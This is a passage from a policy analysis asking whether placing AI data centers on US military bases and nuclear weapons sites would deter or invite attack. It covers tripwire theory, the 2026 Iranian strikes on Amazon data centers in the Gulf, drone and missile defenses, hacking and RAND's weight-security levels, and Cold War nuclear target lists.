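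A data center at Clear could work in the same way, without any threat from the president. The risk would come from the building being next to the radars, and the attacker would have to decide whether to take that risk. Even a small risk should matter. A 1% chance of a war that killed 50 million people means 500,000 deaths on average, a terrible toll for delaying one AI project.

Schelling's most famous example, the West Berlin garrison, worked differently. He wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that its 7,000 American troops could die in a way that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there". Their deaths would push a president to choose war, whereas at Clear a war could grow out of a mistake.

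An attack on a base might both kill service members and look like the start of something larger. But nearly all research on tripwires concerns the deaths of soldiers, so it tests only the half of the argument that draws on Berlin.

### How real tripwires have performed

The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast criticize the idea in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021). They define a tripwire force as one too small to change the local balance of power, and give two reasons why an attacker might ignore it. The first is that the defender's public may not demand revenge. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, yet President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15%. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew.

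Their other reason is that an attacker may hope to win before help arrives and then dare the defender to reverse the result, which strategists call a fait accompli. Their best evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949, the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army he put at 60,000. Stalin refused. By September 1949, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim promised him victory within days.

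One reversal cannot prove that the number of troops was decisive, and Reiter and Poast do not claim that it was. The case should still worry anyone who hopes to rely on a tripwire. The United States did intervene, but Stalin and Kim had misjudged how it would respond, so the small force did not prevent the attack or the larger war that followed.

Reiter and Poast also argue that Britain could have deterred Germany from invading Belgium in 1914 by sending a large force there before the crisis, but that a token force would probably have failed. Britain sent neither, so this case is much more speculative than the Korean one.

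Even Berlin is weaker evidence for tripwires than it once seemed. According to Reiter and Poast, archives opened since Schelling wrote indicate that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. A defender of Schelling could reply that Soviet leaders never considered invading because the garrison made it unthinkable, and the archives can't easily settle that. But American leaders did not behave as though they welcomed the tripwire. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, they took steps to make soldiers' deaths less likely because they did not want to be drawn into a war over the city.

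#### Would the public demand a response?

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested public opinion with experiments. In the first, which they described in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018), 1,200 online participants each read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward randomly varied 15 details, including whether American troops were stationed in the country under attack.

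The presence of troops raised support for American intervention by only about three percentage points, and tens of thousands of troops had no more effect than a few thousand. An alliance treaty raised support by about five points. But support fell by about 17 points when participants read that the United States should expect more than 10,000 military casualties rather than several hundred.

The troops in those scenarios had not come under direct attack, the event that is supposed to set off a tripwire. Musgrave and Ward tested such attacks on American troops abroad in two experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and respondents' answers fit a desire for revenge better than a concern for the country's reputation. In *The tripwire effect* (2023), they concluded that the effect is "at best, far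 weaker" than many analysts and policymakers assume.

These experiments measured how Americans react to hypothetical wars, and a real attack might make them angrier. *Coercion and Provocation*, which also used survey experiments, starts from the observation that threats and force often seem to strengthen a target's resolve. Deterrence also depends on what a foreign leader expects Americans to do, and that leader may not know the survey results.

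#### Evidence that forces abroad do deter

Other research is more favorable to stationing forces where an attack would endanger them. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) uses data since the Second World War to compare American forces on an ally's territory with forces nearby. Deterrence was stronger when a larger share of American military capabilities was on the ally's territory, and it failed more often when a larger share was close but outside. Gartzke and Kagotani argue that a lasting presence signals commitment, whereas forces offshore leave the attacker uncertain.

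A 2020 RAND study, whose summary Strategic Study India (2020) republished, found the clearest deterrent effect for heavy ground forces and less evidence of an effect for more mobile forces. A data center can't move, but heavy ground forces can also fight, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the signal they send from that of the damage they could do. The same problem limits Gartzke and Kagotani's evidence for tripwires, because many of the forces in their data were large.

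Slack (2018), in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, comes closest to supporting the tripwire itself. He argues that a small force can deter a conventional war if the defender can send a larger one afterwards, as the United States could in Alaska. But he also finds that determined attackers turn to methods that do not trigger the tripwire.

### From soldiers to servers

The soldiers in Berlin and Korea were there partly to show that the United States would fight for someone else's territory. An attacker has much less reason to doubt that it would defend its own. A missile strike on a private data center in Texas would bring some American response even without a tripwire. Moving the data center to a base can only make that response stronger or harder to predict, so it adds less deterrence than the Berlin garrison was supposed to.

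Destroying servers is also unlikely to arouse the anger that Schelling had in mind. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Data centers have workers, but an attacker could warn them to leave or try to disable only the power supply. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its troops similarly had orders to overcome the small British garrison without killing anyone, and they did so in the initial invasion. Britain still went to war over the loss of the islands, but an attacker who destroyed a data center would take no territory.

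An attacker could also achieve a fait accompli more easily. North Korea needed days to reach Seoul, whereas missiles could wreck a data center within minutes of arriving. The United States could punish the attacker afterwards, but it could not recover the chips, and replacing them might take a year or more.

The radars at Clear are the main exception. American leaders might respond strongly to an attack there even if nobody died, because they would fear being unable to detect the next missile. Musgrave and Ward's experiments did not test that fear, and Reiter and Poast's cases do not involve it. The evidence against tripwires therefore gives good reason to doubt that a data center at Edwards or Fort Bliss would deter anyone, but much less reason to doubt that one at Clear would.

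### What the attacker would have to know and believe

A rival could easily find out that a data center was on a base. The Air Force and the Army have published the names of the bases and the acreage, and satellites can photograph the construction. The other links are harder to see, and they cannot deter a rival if the United States keeps them secret. A rival might not know whether the radars shared a power supply with the data center, or which building held the Army's servers.

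But advertising the links is also risky. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that rivals could plausibly target data centers that train and run military AI, and notes that Cold War planners kept lists of airfields, missile silos and the facilities that served them. The Army's share of the computers at Fort Bliss might discourage a strike in peacetime. But an enemy already at war with the United States would have accepted much of the risk the tripwire was meant to create, and those computers would give it another reason to attack.

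A rival might also avoid the tripwire by choosing another target. Most American AI compute is on private land. If a company trained a model partly at Clear and partly at a private campus, an attacker could stop much of the work by striking only the private campus.

#### A stronger response than elsewhere

The attacker must also believe that a strike on a base would draw a harsher response than a strike on a private data center. That is hard to judge while nobody knows what response either would draw. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American posture on attacks against AI systems and infrastructure a "significant gap". It recommends a detailed classified plan for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public warning. Its examples of responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which are far less severe than war.

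Schelling's argument still works if the threat is somewhat vague, because a rival who cannot rule out a terrible response may hold back. But the rival needs some reason to expect one. At Clear, that reason is the radars and the 2018 nuclear policy's threat to retaliate for attacks on warning systems. At Savannah River, the rival might expect public fury, but it might also expect the president to take time to investigate. At Paducah, a closed plant, it would have little reason to expect a stronger response than at a private site. The tripwire is therefore most believable at Clear, where its failure would also be most dangerous.

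#### What waiting would cost

Even a believable tripwire can change a government's decision to attack only if the government expects to lose something, but not everything, by waiting. A government that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to strike in the first place, and one that expects to lose everything may strike whatever the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare a race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In its model of the standoff, a country is indifferent between striking first and waiting when the value of success, V, is

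V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here, I is the initial loss from acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the probability that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Suppose I is 10, D is 100 and π is one half. The strike is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 120. A tripwire is meant to raise D. If it doubles D to 200, success must be worth more than 220.

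The formula assumes that a country loses nothing by waiting. But in the paper's model of the AGI race, a country that waits and comes second loses almost everything. If waiting meant a loss of 60 in the first example, the value of success needed to justify a strike would fall from 120 to zero.

The American nuclear arsenal would survive a strike on a data center, so the attacker would have to fear retaliation, as in the standoff. But the attacker might also fear that American AI would soon make it powerless, as in the race. The more seriously a government fears this, the less a tripwire will restrain it, and a government that did not seriously fear it would be unlikely to consider bombing the United States at all.

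The fear may be exaggerated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another. A rival that fell behind might catch up by stealing the leader's model weights, which AI companies' current security could not reliably prevent. A government that believed this would see less danger in waiting, so a tripwire would be more likely to restrain it.

### Sabotage that does not trip the wire

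The source of a cyberattack may be much harder to identify than the source of a missile strike. Sabotage may also go unnoticed, because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, the results of training an AI model are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong. If a sabotaged model turned out worse than its developers expected, they might blame a software bug. The United States cannot retaliate for an attack it has not noticed, and it would hesitate to retaliate if it could not identify the attacker.

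A rival who feared the consequences of bombing Clear could try to corrupt the training run instead, and the nearby radars would not deter that. Slack describes this kind of substitution.

Supporters of co-location can reply that a tripwire that pushed rivals from missiles to hacking would have made everyone safer, because corrupting a training run is far less likely to start a war than firing missiles at Alaska. They can also argue that hackers would achieve less than missiles would. *Against racing to AGI* notes that cyberattacks causing severe damage to a chosen target have been rare, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. But some of its evidence dates from 2022, and the paper says that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

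The reply is persuasive about missiles, but accepting it means accepting that the tripwire would not protect the AI project. It also depends on the assumption that rivals would attack with missiles if there were no tripwire. It seems likely that they would choose hacking anyway, in which case the tripwire would make no difference.

### A shield for reckless development

A tripwire that worked could also weaken the deterrence that MAIM relies on. Under MAIM, the fear of sabotage is supposed to stop governments from rushing to build dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher write that such an arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it. A developer whose data center was too dangerous to attack would have less reason to slow down, test its models carefully or reassure foreign governments.

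Hendrycks and colleagues draw a comparison with missile defense. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defenses against nuclear missiles because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. A tripwire has no interceptors, but it could also make a country feel safe from retaliation by making a rival afraid to use its missiles.

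A tripwire gives a reckless developer little protection while rivals can still sabotage its training runs through software. If AI companies became very hard to hack, the tripwire would matter more, but the danger would also grow. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile attacks and be dangerously unstable. A rival convinced that it faced disaster would have to either accept it or fire at a military base.

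The critics' two objections therefore cannot both fully apply at once. The tripwire does little to protect AI projects, including reckless ones, if hacking remains easy, but it might protect them too well if hacking becomes difficult.

Defenders might also say that the threat of sabotage is a poor way to make AI safe. It could provoke a war, and a rival might attack a careful project by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* adds that sabotage would probably only slow AI down, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers manage without enormous data centers. Those are good reasons to prefer regulation or an international agreement, but neither exists yet on a scale that could restrain the leading developers. A tripwire that weakened the threat of sabotage would therefore remove one restraint before governments had agreed on another.

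## Does a base protect a data center from attack?

A tripwire, if it works, works by making the consequences of an attack worse. A base might also protect a data center directly, by making the attack fail. Major General Taylor had this kind of protection in mind when he argued for keeping the military's servers on bases, and the Energy Department advertised its sites as secure.

A large private campus already has fences, guards, cameras and alarms. The extra protection a base provides, if any, depends on whether the threat is an intruder, a drone, a missile or a hacker.

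### Who would guard the leased land

The military has published little about how data centers on its bases would be protected. The Air Force's answers to common questions about its leases cover power, water and permits at length but do not mention guards, air defenses or protection from hackers. The parcels at Edwards Air Force Base line the perimeter, so the Air Force could fairly easily move the fence to leave them outside. The data center's owner would then presumably hire private guards, as it would anywhere else. Under the Army's November terms, the developer handles security whether or not the fence moves.

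The Energy Department's weapons sites have some of the best-armed guards in the country. They mainly protect plutonium, enriched uranium and warhead parts, which the department keeps in small, heavily fenced areas. The rest of a site can be much more open. Public highways cross the Savannah River Site, for example. When NNSA chose Amentum for lease talks there, it did not announce who would guard the data center. At Portsmouth, most of the data center campus would be on private land, where federal guards would have no special role.

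A tenant might still benefit from armed police nearby who could respond quickly, especially at a remote base, where the county sheriff might be an hour away.

### Intruders and insiders

The most famous security failure at a guarded nuclear site happened at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that stores highly enriched uranium. Early on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the outside wall of the uranium storehouse. They painted slogans on it and splashed it with blood before a guard confronted them. The Energy Department's inspector general found that an important security camera had been broken for about six months and that guards had grown used to false alarms.

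The break-in shows that a site's reputation is poor evidence of its security on a given night, but it does not prove that Y-12 was easy to rob. The activists never got inside the building and did not try to escape or fight. A better-prepared group would have faced guards trained to kill anyone trying to steal uranium. The government replaced the security contractor afterwards. A data center several miles from the storehouse would have been less protected than the storehouse.

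Insiders are harder to stop, because a data center must let them in. Thousands of construction workers may pass through a large campus before it opens, followed by technicians who repair the servers. Most military bases check visitors' identities and criminal records, which would catch a known criminal but probably not someone recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A private company can run similar checks.

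Doing classified work would do more to protect a data center from its own employees, because staff who work with Top Secret systems must pass a long background investigation. But companies already run classified data centers off base under the same rules. A base therefore gives a tenant some extra protection from intruders if the building is inside the fence, but almost none from the tenant's own employees.

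### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Until 2026, nobody had much evidence of how data centers would fare in an air attack. On February 28, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states in return. Drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to damage a third in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). It was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data center, according to Reuters' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*.

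The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. Amazon groups its data centers into zones, up to 60 miles apart within a region, so that one can take over when another fails. This works well when a single building has a fault. But Halverson reported in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech's exposure* that the attack seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and left the third straining under the extra traffic.

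Iran attacked again on April 1, hitting an Amazon facility in Bahrain, where the interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain, causes temporary disruption* (2026). The next day, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. No independent source has confirmed that claim.

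Six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*. The company blamed damage beyond what its services were designed to withstand. In Bahrain, later attacks may have caused part of that damage. About five computing services were working again at each location, while more than 130 in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain were still disrupted, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

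Most customers had recovered anyway because they could run their work from copies in other regions. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that they had restored their work from backups or copied data that was still accessible.

#### Good air defenses let some drones through

The UAE is one of the best-defended countries in the world. TRENDS Research, an Emirati think tank, describes six layers of defense, from long-range American interceptors to small short-range missiles. By March 3 the country had detected 812 drones and shot down 755, about 93%, according to official figures collected in *Factbox-Iranian missiles and drones fired at Gulf countries* (Mills, 2026). The other 57 fell inside the country. Only one of 186 ballistic missiles landed on Emirati territory.

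These are the government's own figures. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States has not independently verified the Gulf states' interception rates, though they resemble Ukraine's best results against Russia. The Gulf states generally use helicopters, planes and short-range weapons to shoot down drones, rather than Patriot missiles, their main defense against ballistic missiles. A base with a Patriot battery could therefore still be poorly protected against drones.

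American bases nearby were not safe either. On the first day of the war, Bahrain's military claimed to have shot down 45 missiles and nine drones, but others damaged the naval base in Manama, the capital, where the US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters, according to Defense One's *Iranian drones damage US Navy base in Bahrain; Americans evacuate* (2026). One video appeared to show a drone hitting a radar. The Navy told its people to leave the neighborhood around the base because it was no longer safe.

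Many of the weapons fired at Bahrain were aimed at that headquarters, according to Defense One's *'It sounded relentless'* (2026). A data center next door would have shared the base's air defenses but would also have been close to one of Iran's main targets. Missile defenses did better in a later attack on Kuwait and Bahrain, when six of seven Iranian missiles were met by interceptors and the seventh missed its target, according to an initial assessment by CENTCOM, the US military command for the region.

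#### Why Iran chose data centers

Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain data center because of the role of such centers in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war* (Kahn, 2026). The US military uses Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence work. But nobody has publicly established that the military used the data centers Iran hit, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

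Fars gave this reason after the attack, but Iran probably had others. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, argue that the strikes let Iran punish American companies and their customers while threatening further attacks if it did not get what it wanted. Iran later named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. The strikes are therefore only moderate evidence that military work makes a data center a target.

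Military work can also change a data center's legal status. Under the laws of war, an attacker must presume a building is civilian unless there is good reason to think otherwise. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that once a data center makes an effective contribution to military action, most lawyers would treat the whole building as a military objective. Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt argue that an attacker who could destroy the military servers alone would still have to spare the rest.

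A commercial data center does not lose its civilian status just by being on a base. But at Fort Bliss and Dugway, the Army's share of the computing would give an enemy a good legal argument for attacking. The law may not restrain a government determined to strike, but a government that cares about its allies' opinion would find it harder to justify attacking a purely commercial campus in the countryside.

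#### What carries over to the United States

Amazon's Gulf data centers are within about 200 miles of Iran. The kind of drone Iran used could not fly from Iran to Texas, and few countries have missiles that could reach the continental United States. That makes an air attack much less likely there than in the Gulf. But distance protects a private campus in Texas just as well as it protects Fort Bliss.

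Distance also protects against drones less reliably than it seems to. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and launched them near several air bases, including one in Siberia, destroying or damaging bombers. The bases were among Russia's most important, and the bombers made them attractive targets. This attack is a closer comparison for the American program than the Gulf strikes because it took place deep inside a large country with strong air defenses.

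An AI developer whose campus was attacked might also suffer more than Amazon's customers did. The developer can keep copies of a model in another state, but it can resume training from the latest copy only if it has enough spare chips there. If a single campus holds most of a company's chips, losing it could stop training for months.

The UAE is considering how to protect its planned five-gigawatt AI campus. BolNews, citing Reuters, lists the options as spreading the data centers across the country, building some underground, using blast-resistant concrete and installing drone and missile interceptors. The American offers do not appear to require anything similar. A company could take the first three precautions on private land, but it would need the government's help to install interceptors.

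### Drones over American bases

Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases without anyone stopping them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that unidentified drones had appeared over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to some of the country's most advanced fighter jets, for 17 days in December 2023. In December 2024, Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio briefly closed its airspace because of drones. General Gregory Guillot, who commands the forces that defend North America, told senators in February 2025 that the military had counted about 350 drone sightings at 100 bases in the previous year.

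None of these drones attacked anything, and some may have belonged to hobbyists. But the military struggled to work out who was flying them, which suggests that it would have struggled to stop an attack.

Federal law was part of the problem because it treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down is normally a crime. Jamming its radio signals is also normally a crime. Section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code makes an exception that lets troops track, jam, seize or destroy a drone that threatens certain facilities, including those that support nuclear forces, missile warning and weapons testing. Guillot said that only about half of domestic bases qualified.

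Clear appears to qualify because of its radars, and Edwards, Arnold and Dugway because they test weapons or other military equipment. An ammunition depot might qualify under a separate part of the law. A base that mainly trains soldiers would have a weaker case. The Energy Department has a similar power at sites that store or use the nuclear materials needed for bombs. This power covers Savannah River and Y-12 but may not cover a closed plant like Paducah.

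The government has since loosened these limits. In December 2025 Congress gave trained state and local police some power to stop dangerous drones. This narrows a base's legal advantage over a private campus, because local police might now be able to protect the campus too. In January 2026 the Pentagon gave commanders more freedom to act beyond the fence, which might help a tenant whose data center is just outside it.

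A private company can't legally jam or shoot down a drone, so a base has an advantage. The size of that advantage depends on whether the base has the right equipment and whether its commander would use it to protect a tenant. The law allows the military to use drone defenses to protect military facilities, and a drone hovering over a commercial data center might not threaten one. The Air Force and the Army could settle this by stating in each lease whether the base's drone defenses cover the tenant's buildings, but they have not announced such a term.

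### Missiles

Most American bases have no defenses against missiles. The Washington, D.C., area is the only part of the country known to have ground-based air defenses permanently on duty. Elsewhere the military relies mainly on fighter jets, which can intercept a hijacked airliner or a bomber much more easily than a low-flying cruise missile.

Fort Bliss is home to air defense units, but they train there and deploy abroad, and there is no public sign that they keep launchers on alert over El Paso. Using their launchers to defend a data center would also leave fewer for use elsewhere. Park reports that the Gulf states were running short of interceptors within three weeks and that any wartime resupply would have to come from American stocks.

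The United States also has 44 long-range interceptors, most of them at Fort Greely in Alaska and the rest in California. They are meant to stop a few nuclear missiles from a country such as North Korea, not a large attack by Russia or China. Because they destroy warheads in space, they can defend most of the country at once. The military might try to shoot down two ballistic missiles heading for Alaska, as in the example of an attack on Clear, but it would have the same reason to try if they were heading for a private campus in Texas.

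Trump wants a much larger system, called Golden Dome, with interceptors on the ground and in orbit. In January 2025 he ordered planning to begin, and in May he said the system would cost about $175 billion and take about three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone could cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. The system was still in development in late 2026, and critics doubt it could stop a large attack no matter how much is spent.

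Golden Dome could eventually make a base safer than a private campus, but only if the military chose to defend the base more heavily than the campus. Trump's order asked officials for a ranked list of places to protect from a nuclear attack. The government does not appear to have published it. The mostly private campus at Portsmouth might rank above a small data center on an Army depot.

For now, then, a base adds little or no protection from missiles, beyond whatever fear of a wider war it creates.

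### Hackers

Hackers can reach a data center wherever it is. The military's cyber teams mainly defend the Pentagon's own networks. A commercial tenant would run its own network and connect it to customers over private cables, so the military's teams would not normally monitor that network.

The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, offers free cybersecurity services to companies with Pentagon contracts, whether or not they operate on a base. The Air Force has told bidders in Alaska that their plans must not depend on selling it any computing, according to its *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026). A developer at Clear might therefore have weaker ties to the military's cyber defenders than Amazon does at an ordinary data center in Virginia.

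Military and nuclear networks are not always safer, either. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into organizations around the world, including the National Nuclear Security Administration. The Energy Department said the attack affected very few of its systems, and the press reported no sign that the hackers had taken classified information. Microsoft blamed groups based in China, two of which it linked to the Chinese government.

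The flaw existed only in copies of SharePoint that organizations ran on their own servers. The Energy Department said the damage was limited because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud version, which did not have the flaw. In this case, Microsoft's commercial data centers were safer than the servers of the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. This is only one incident, and Chinese hackers have broken into Microsoft's cloud too, but it is a good reason not to assume that building a data center next to a weapons plant makes it harder to hack.

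#### The RAND security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) offers a more careful way to judge this. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to keep from stealing its model.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
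| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A government that feared losing an AI race would probably treat the leading American model as a top-priority target, so a developer would need level 5 to keep that government out. RAND judged that reaching level 5 would take at least five years and require help from national security agencies. No AI company was close at the time.

A base would supply only a small part of what RAND recommends. Armed guards and controlled entry would make it harder to physically tamper with the servers. But the developer would also have to keep fewer copies of the weights, restrict which employees can read them, use chips that keep data encrypted during processing, and hire experts to find gaps in its defenses by attacking them. These last measures depend on how the company designs and runs its systems, and it could take them on private land too.

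RAND's security levels are about theft, but a rival trying to stop an AI project would want to corrupt the model or shut down the data center. Many of the precautions against theft would also help here, because a hacker who can't get into the system can't easily change anything in it. They would do less to protect a separate power plant.

The government could do more to prevent hacking by setting lease terms than by guarding the site. It could lease land only to companies that meet a chosen security level, and require inspections to check that they do. Those terms would revive and extend the rules on protecting model weights in Biden's order. The Army has taken a step in that direction by preferring data centers that can handle Top Secret work, but a developer could still win a lease without meeting that standard.

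## Does compute add risk at a site that is already a nuclear target?

A base offers a data center little protection from missiles, and the data center might give an enemy a new reason to fire them. A skeptic would say it adds very little risk, at least at the weapons plants, because an enemy planning a nuclear war would probably target Savannah River and Oak Ridge anyway for their weapons work.

### What the old target lists show

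Russia and China do not publish their target lists, so nobody outside those governments can confirm that either site is on one. The public evidence is indirect and comes mostly from American plans to attack similar plants in the Soviet Union.

Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) is the most detailed source. In it, the officers in charge of America's nuclear bombers worked out what weapons they would need for a war with the Soviet bloc. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, published the study in 2015 and knows of no comparable list that any government has declassified.

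The planners wanted to destroy Soviet "air power" before turning to the rest of the economy. They defined air power so broadly that it included the "atomic industry", and they assigned their most powerful weapons to this first phase. The target list included five atomic research centers in Moscow alone. But the study was a request for weapons, not a final war plan, and the planners expected to revise it.

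The first unified American nuclear war plan, produced in 1960, centered on a massive strike against military and industrial targets together, as Burr explains in *The Creation of SIOP-62* (2004). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also works on arms control, later tried to reconstruct the plan then in force from public sources. Its report *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001) simulates an American attack whose targets include Russia's warhead design and production complex.

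The group also reprinted the codes that American military databases used in 1999 to classify installations. They include codes for nuclear weapon fabrication, gaseous diffusion plants like those at Paducah and Portsmouth, missile-warning radars like the one at Clear, and "automatic data processing installations". The last code shows that American officials already thought computer centers worth cataloguing. A code does not prove that anyone planned an attack, since Federal Reserve banks have one too.

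GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, gives the skeptic less support. It lists missile launchers, bomber airfields and weapons storage sites as examples of nuclear targets, but no production plants. Since these are only examples, the omission may not be significant.

Only one of these documents, *Nuclear Attack Planning Base* (1987), estimates the effects of an attack on the United States. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, tried to choose targets as a Soviet planner would, then estimated the danger to each county. It found that 19% of Americans lived where the blast would be most severe. But FEMA admitted that the estimate could not claim "total realism", and its account of the method does not name Savannah River or Oak Ridge.

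The skeptic is therefore probably right about Russia. If American planners targeted Soviet warhead plants for decades, Soviet planners very likely targeted American ones, and Russian planners have had little reason to stop. China is harder to judge because it has far fewer warheads and might save them for cities and military bases.

### A large nuclear war

In an attack by hundreds of warheads, the data center would make little difference. Based on the Natural Resources Defense Council's figures, a 100-kiloton warhead exploding on the ground could wreck most ordinary buildings within about 1.4 miles. A strike on the tritium buildings would also destroy a data center that close to them. Destroying a data center ten miles away might take a separate warhead, but that would also be true if it were on private land.

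An enemy might well want to destroy the data center. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a hypothetical attack meant to do as much economic damage as possible with only ten missiles or bombers. Its targets were oil refineries, because there were few of them, they took a long time to build, and the economy could not easily do without them. The largest AI campuses increasingly fit that description, but so do the ones that Meta and Oracle are building on private land near El Paso. The risk therefore applies to large AI campuses in general and has little to do with whether they are on federal sites.

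If anything, co-location makes an attack slightly easier. The Soviet Union had a program to disperse its industry so that each warhead would destroy fewer factories, but the CIA judged that the Soviets appeared to be undoing that dispersal by building new facilities inside or near existing ones. Building a data center a few hundred yards from a weapons plant would repeat the mistake, although the data center's owner would bear the loss and the plant would be in no more danger.

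#### Could data centers draw warheads away from cities?

The Intercept compared the spread of data centers to the "nuclear sponge", the idea that American missile silos protect cities by soaking up enemy warheads. The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in underground silos on the northern Plains. The silos are miles apart and heavily reinforced, so an attacker would need at least one accurate warhead for each, leaving fewer to use on cities such as New York or Chicago.

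Data centers would do little to draw warheads away from other targets, because they are ordinary buildings above ground and one or two warheads could destroy a whole campus. A data center close to the weapons plant at Savannah River might not require any extra warheads. Even a dozen federal campuses would use up very little of an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Using missile silos as a "sponge" to absorb enemy warheads also endangers the people who live near them. An attacker would explode its warheads at ground level to destroy the silos, which produces far more radioactive fallout than exploding them in the air. FEMA treated the entire continental United States as at risk from fallout.

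The comparison supports Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build in remote places. In the 1979 study, a similar attack on American refineries would have killed more than five million people if all the weapons exploded in the air, largely because the refineries were close to big cities. But private land can be just as remote as a federal site.

### A crisis short of nuclear war

A rival might instead want to stop an American AI project but badly want to avoid a nuclear war. That rival would have almost no reason to attack Savannah River if the site had no data center.

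Destroying the tritium plant would not help the rival in a crisis lasting days or weeks. Tritium decays by only about a tenth of one percent a week, so American warheads would be as dangerous a month after the attack as the day before. Destroying Y-12 at Oak Ridge would stop production of new uranium parts but would not disable any warhead already on a submarine. An enemy planning for decades of rivalry might care more about these plants, especially since NNSA's *FY 2027 Budget Request* makes modernizing weapons production one of its main goals, but it would still have no reason to hurry.

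The 1956 planners put the atomic industry in the urgent first phase, but they were planning for a war that was already nuclear. American plans later became more selective. GAO explained that the president had both small and large attack options, that planners considered each target's urgency, and that they could leave an important installation out of a particular option because of concern about nearby damage. Under declassified guidance published by the National Security Archive, commanders were to limit the scope of the violence and hold vital enemy targets "hostage", sparing them while threatening to destroy them later.

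A rival that thought in a similar way could plan to strike Savannah River in an all-out war but spare it in any smaller one. FEMA assumed that Soviet priorities would stay much the same in any scenario. That assumption was convenient for planning shelters, but it is a poor guide to a crisis in which both sides are trying to hold back.

A data center could give the rival an urgent reason to attack, which it lacked before. If a company were a month from finishing a model the rival feared, an attack after that month would come too late to stop it. The skeptic's argument therefore fails in the situation that worries critics most. Savannah River would otherwise be fairly safe in such a crisis, so nearly all of the danger there would come from the data center.

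Iran's attacks on Amazon show that governments strike data centers and that such strikes need not start a nuclear war. The attacks are weak evidence about an attack on South Carolina, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already under heavy bombardment.

Clear Space Force Station falls somewhere in between, because an enemy in a regional war might attack its radars anyway. A data center there would add a second reason to attack.

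#### Radioactive and toxic releases

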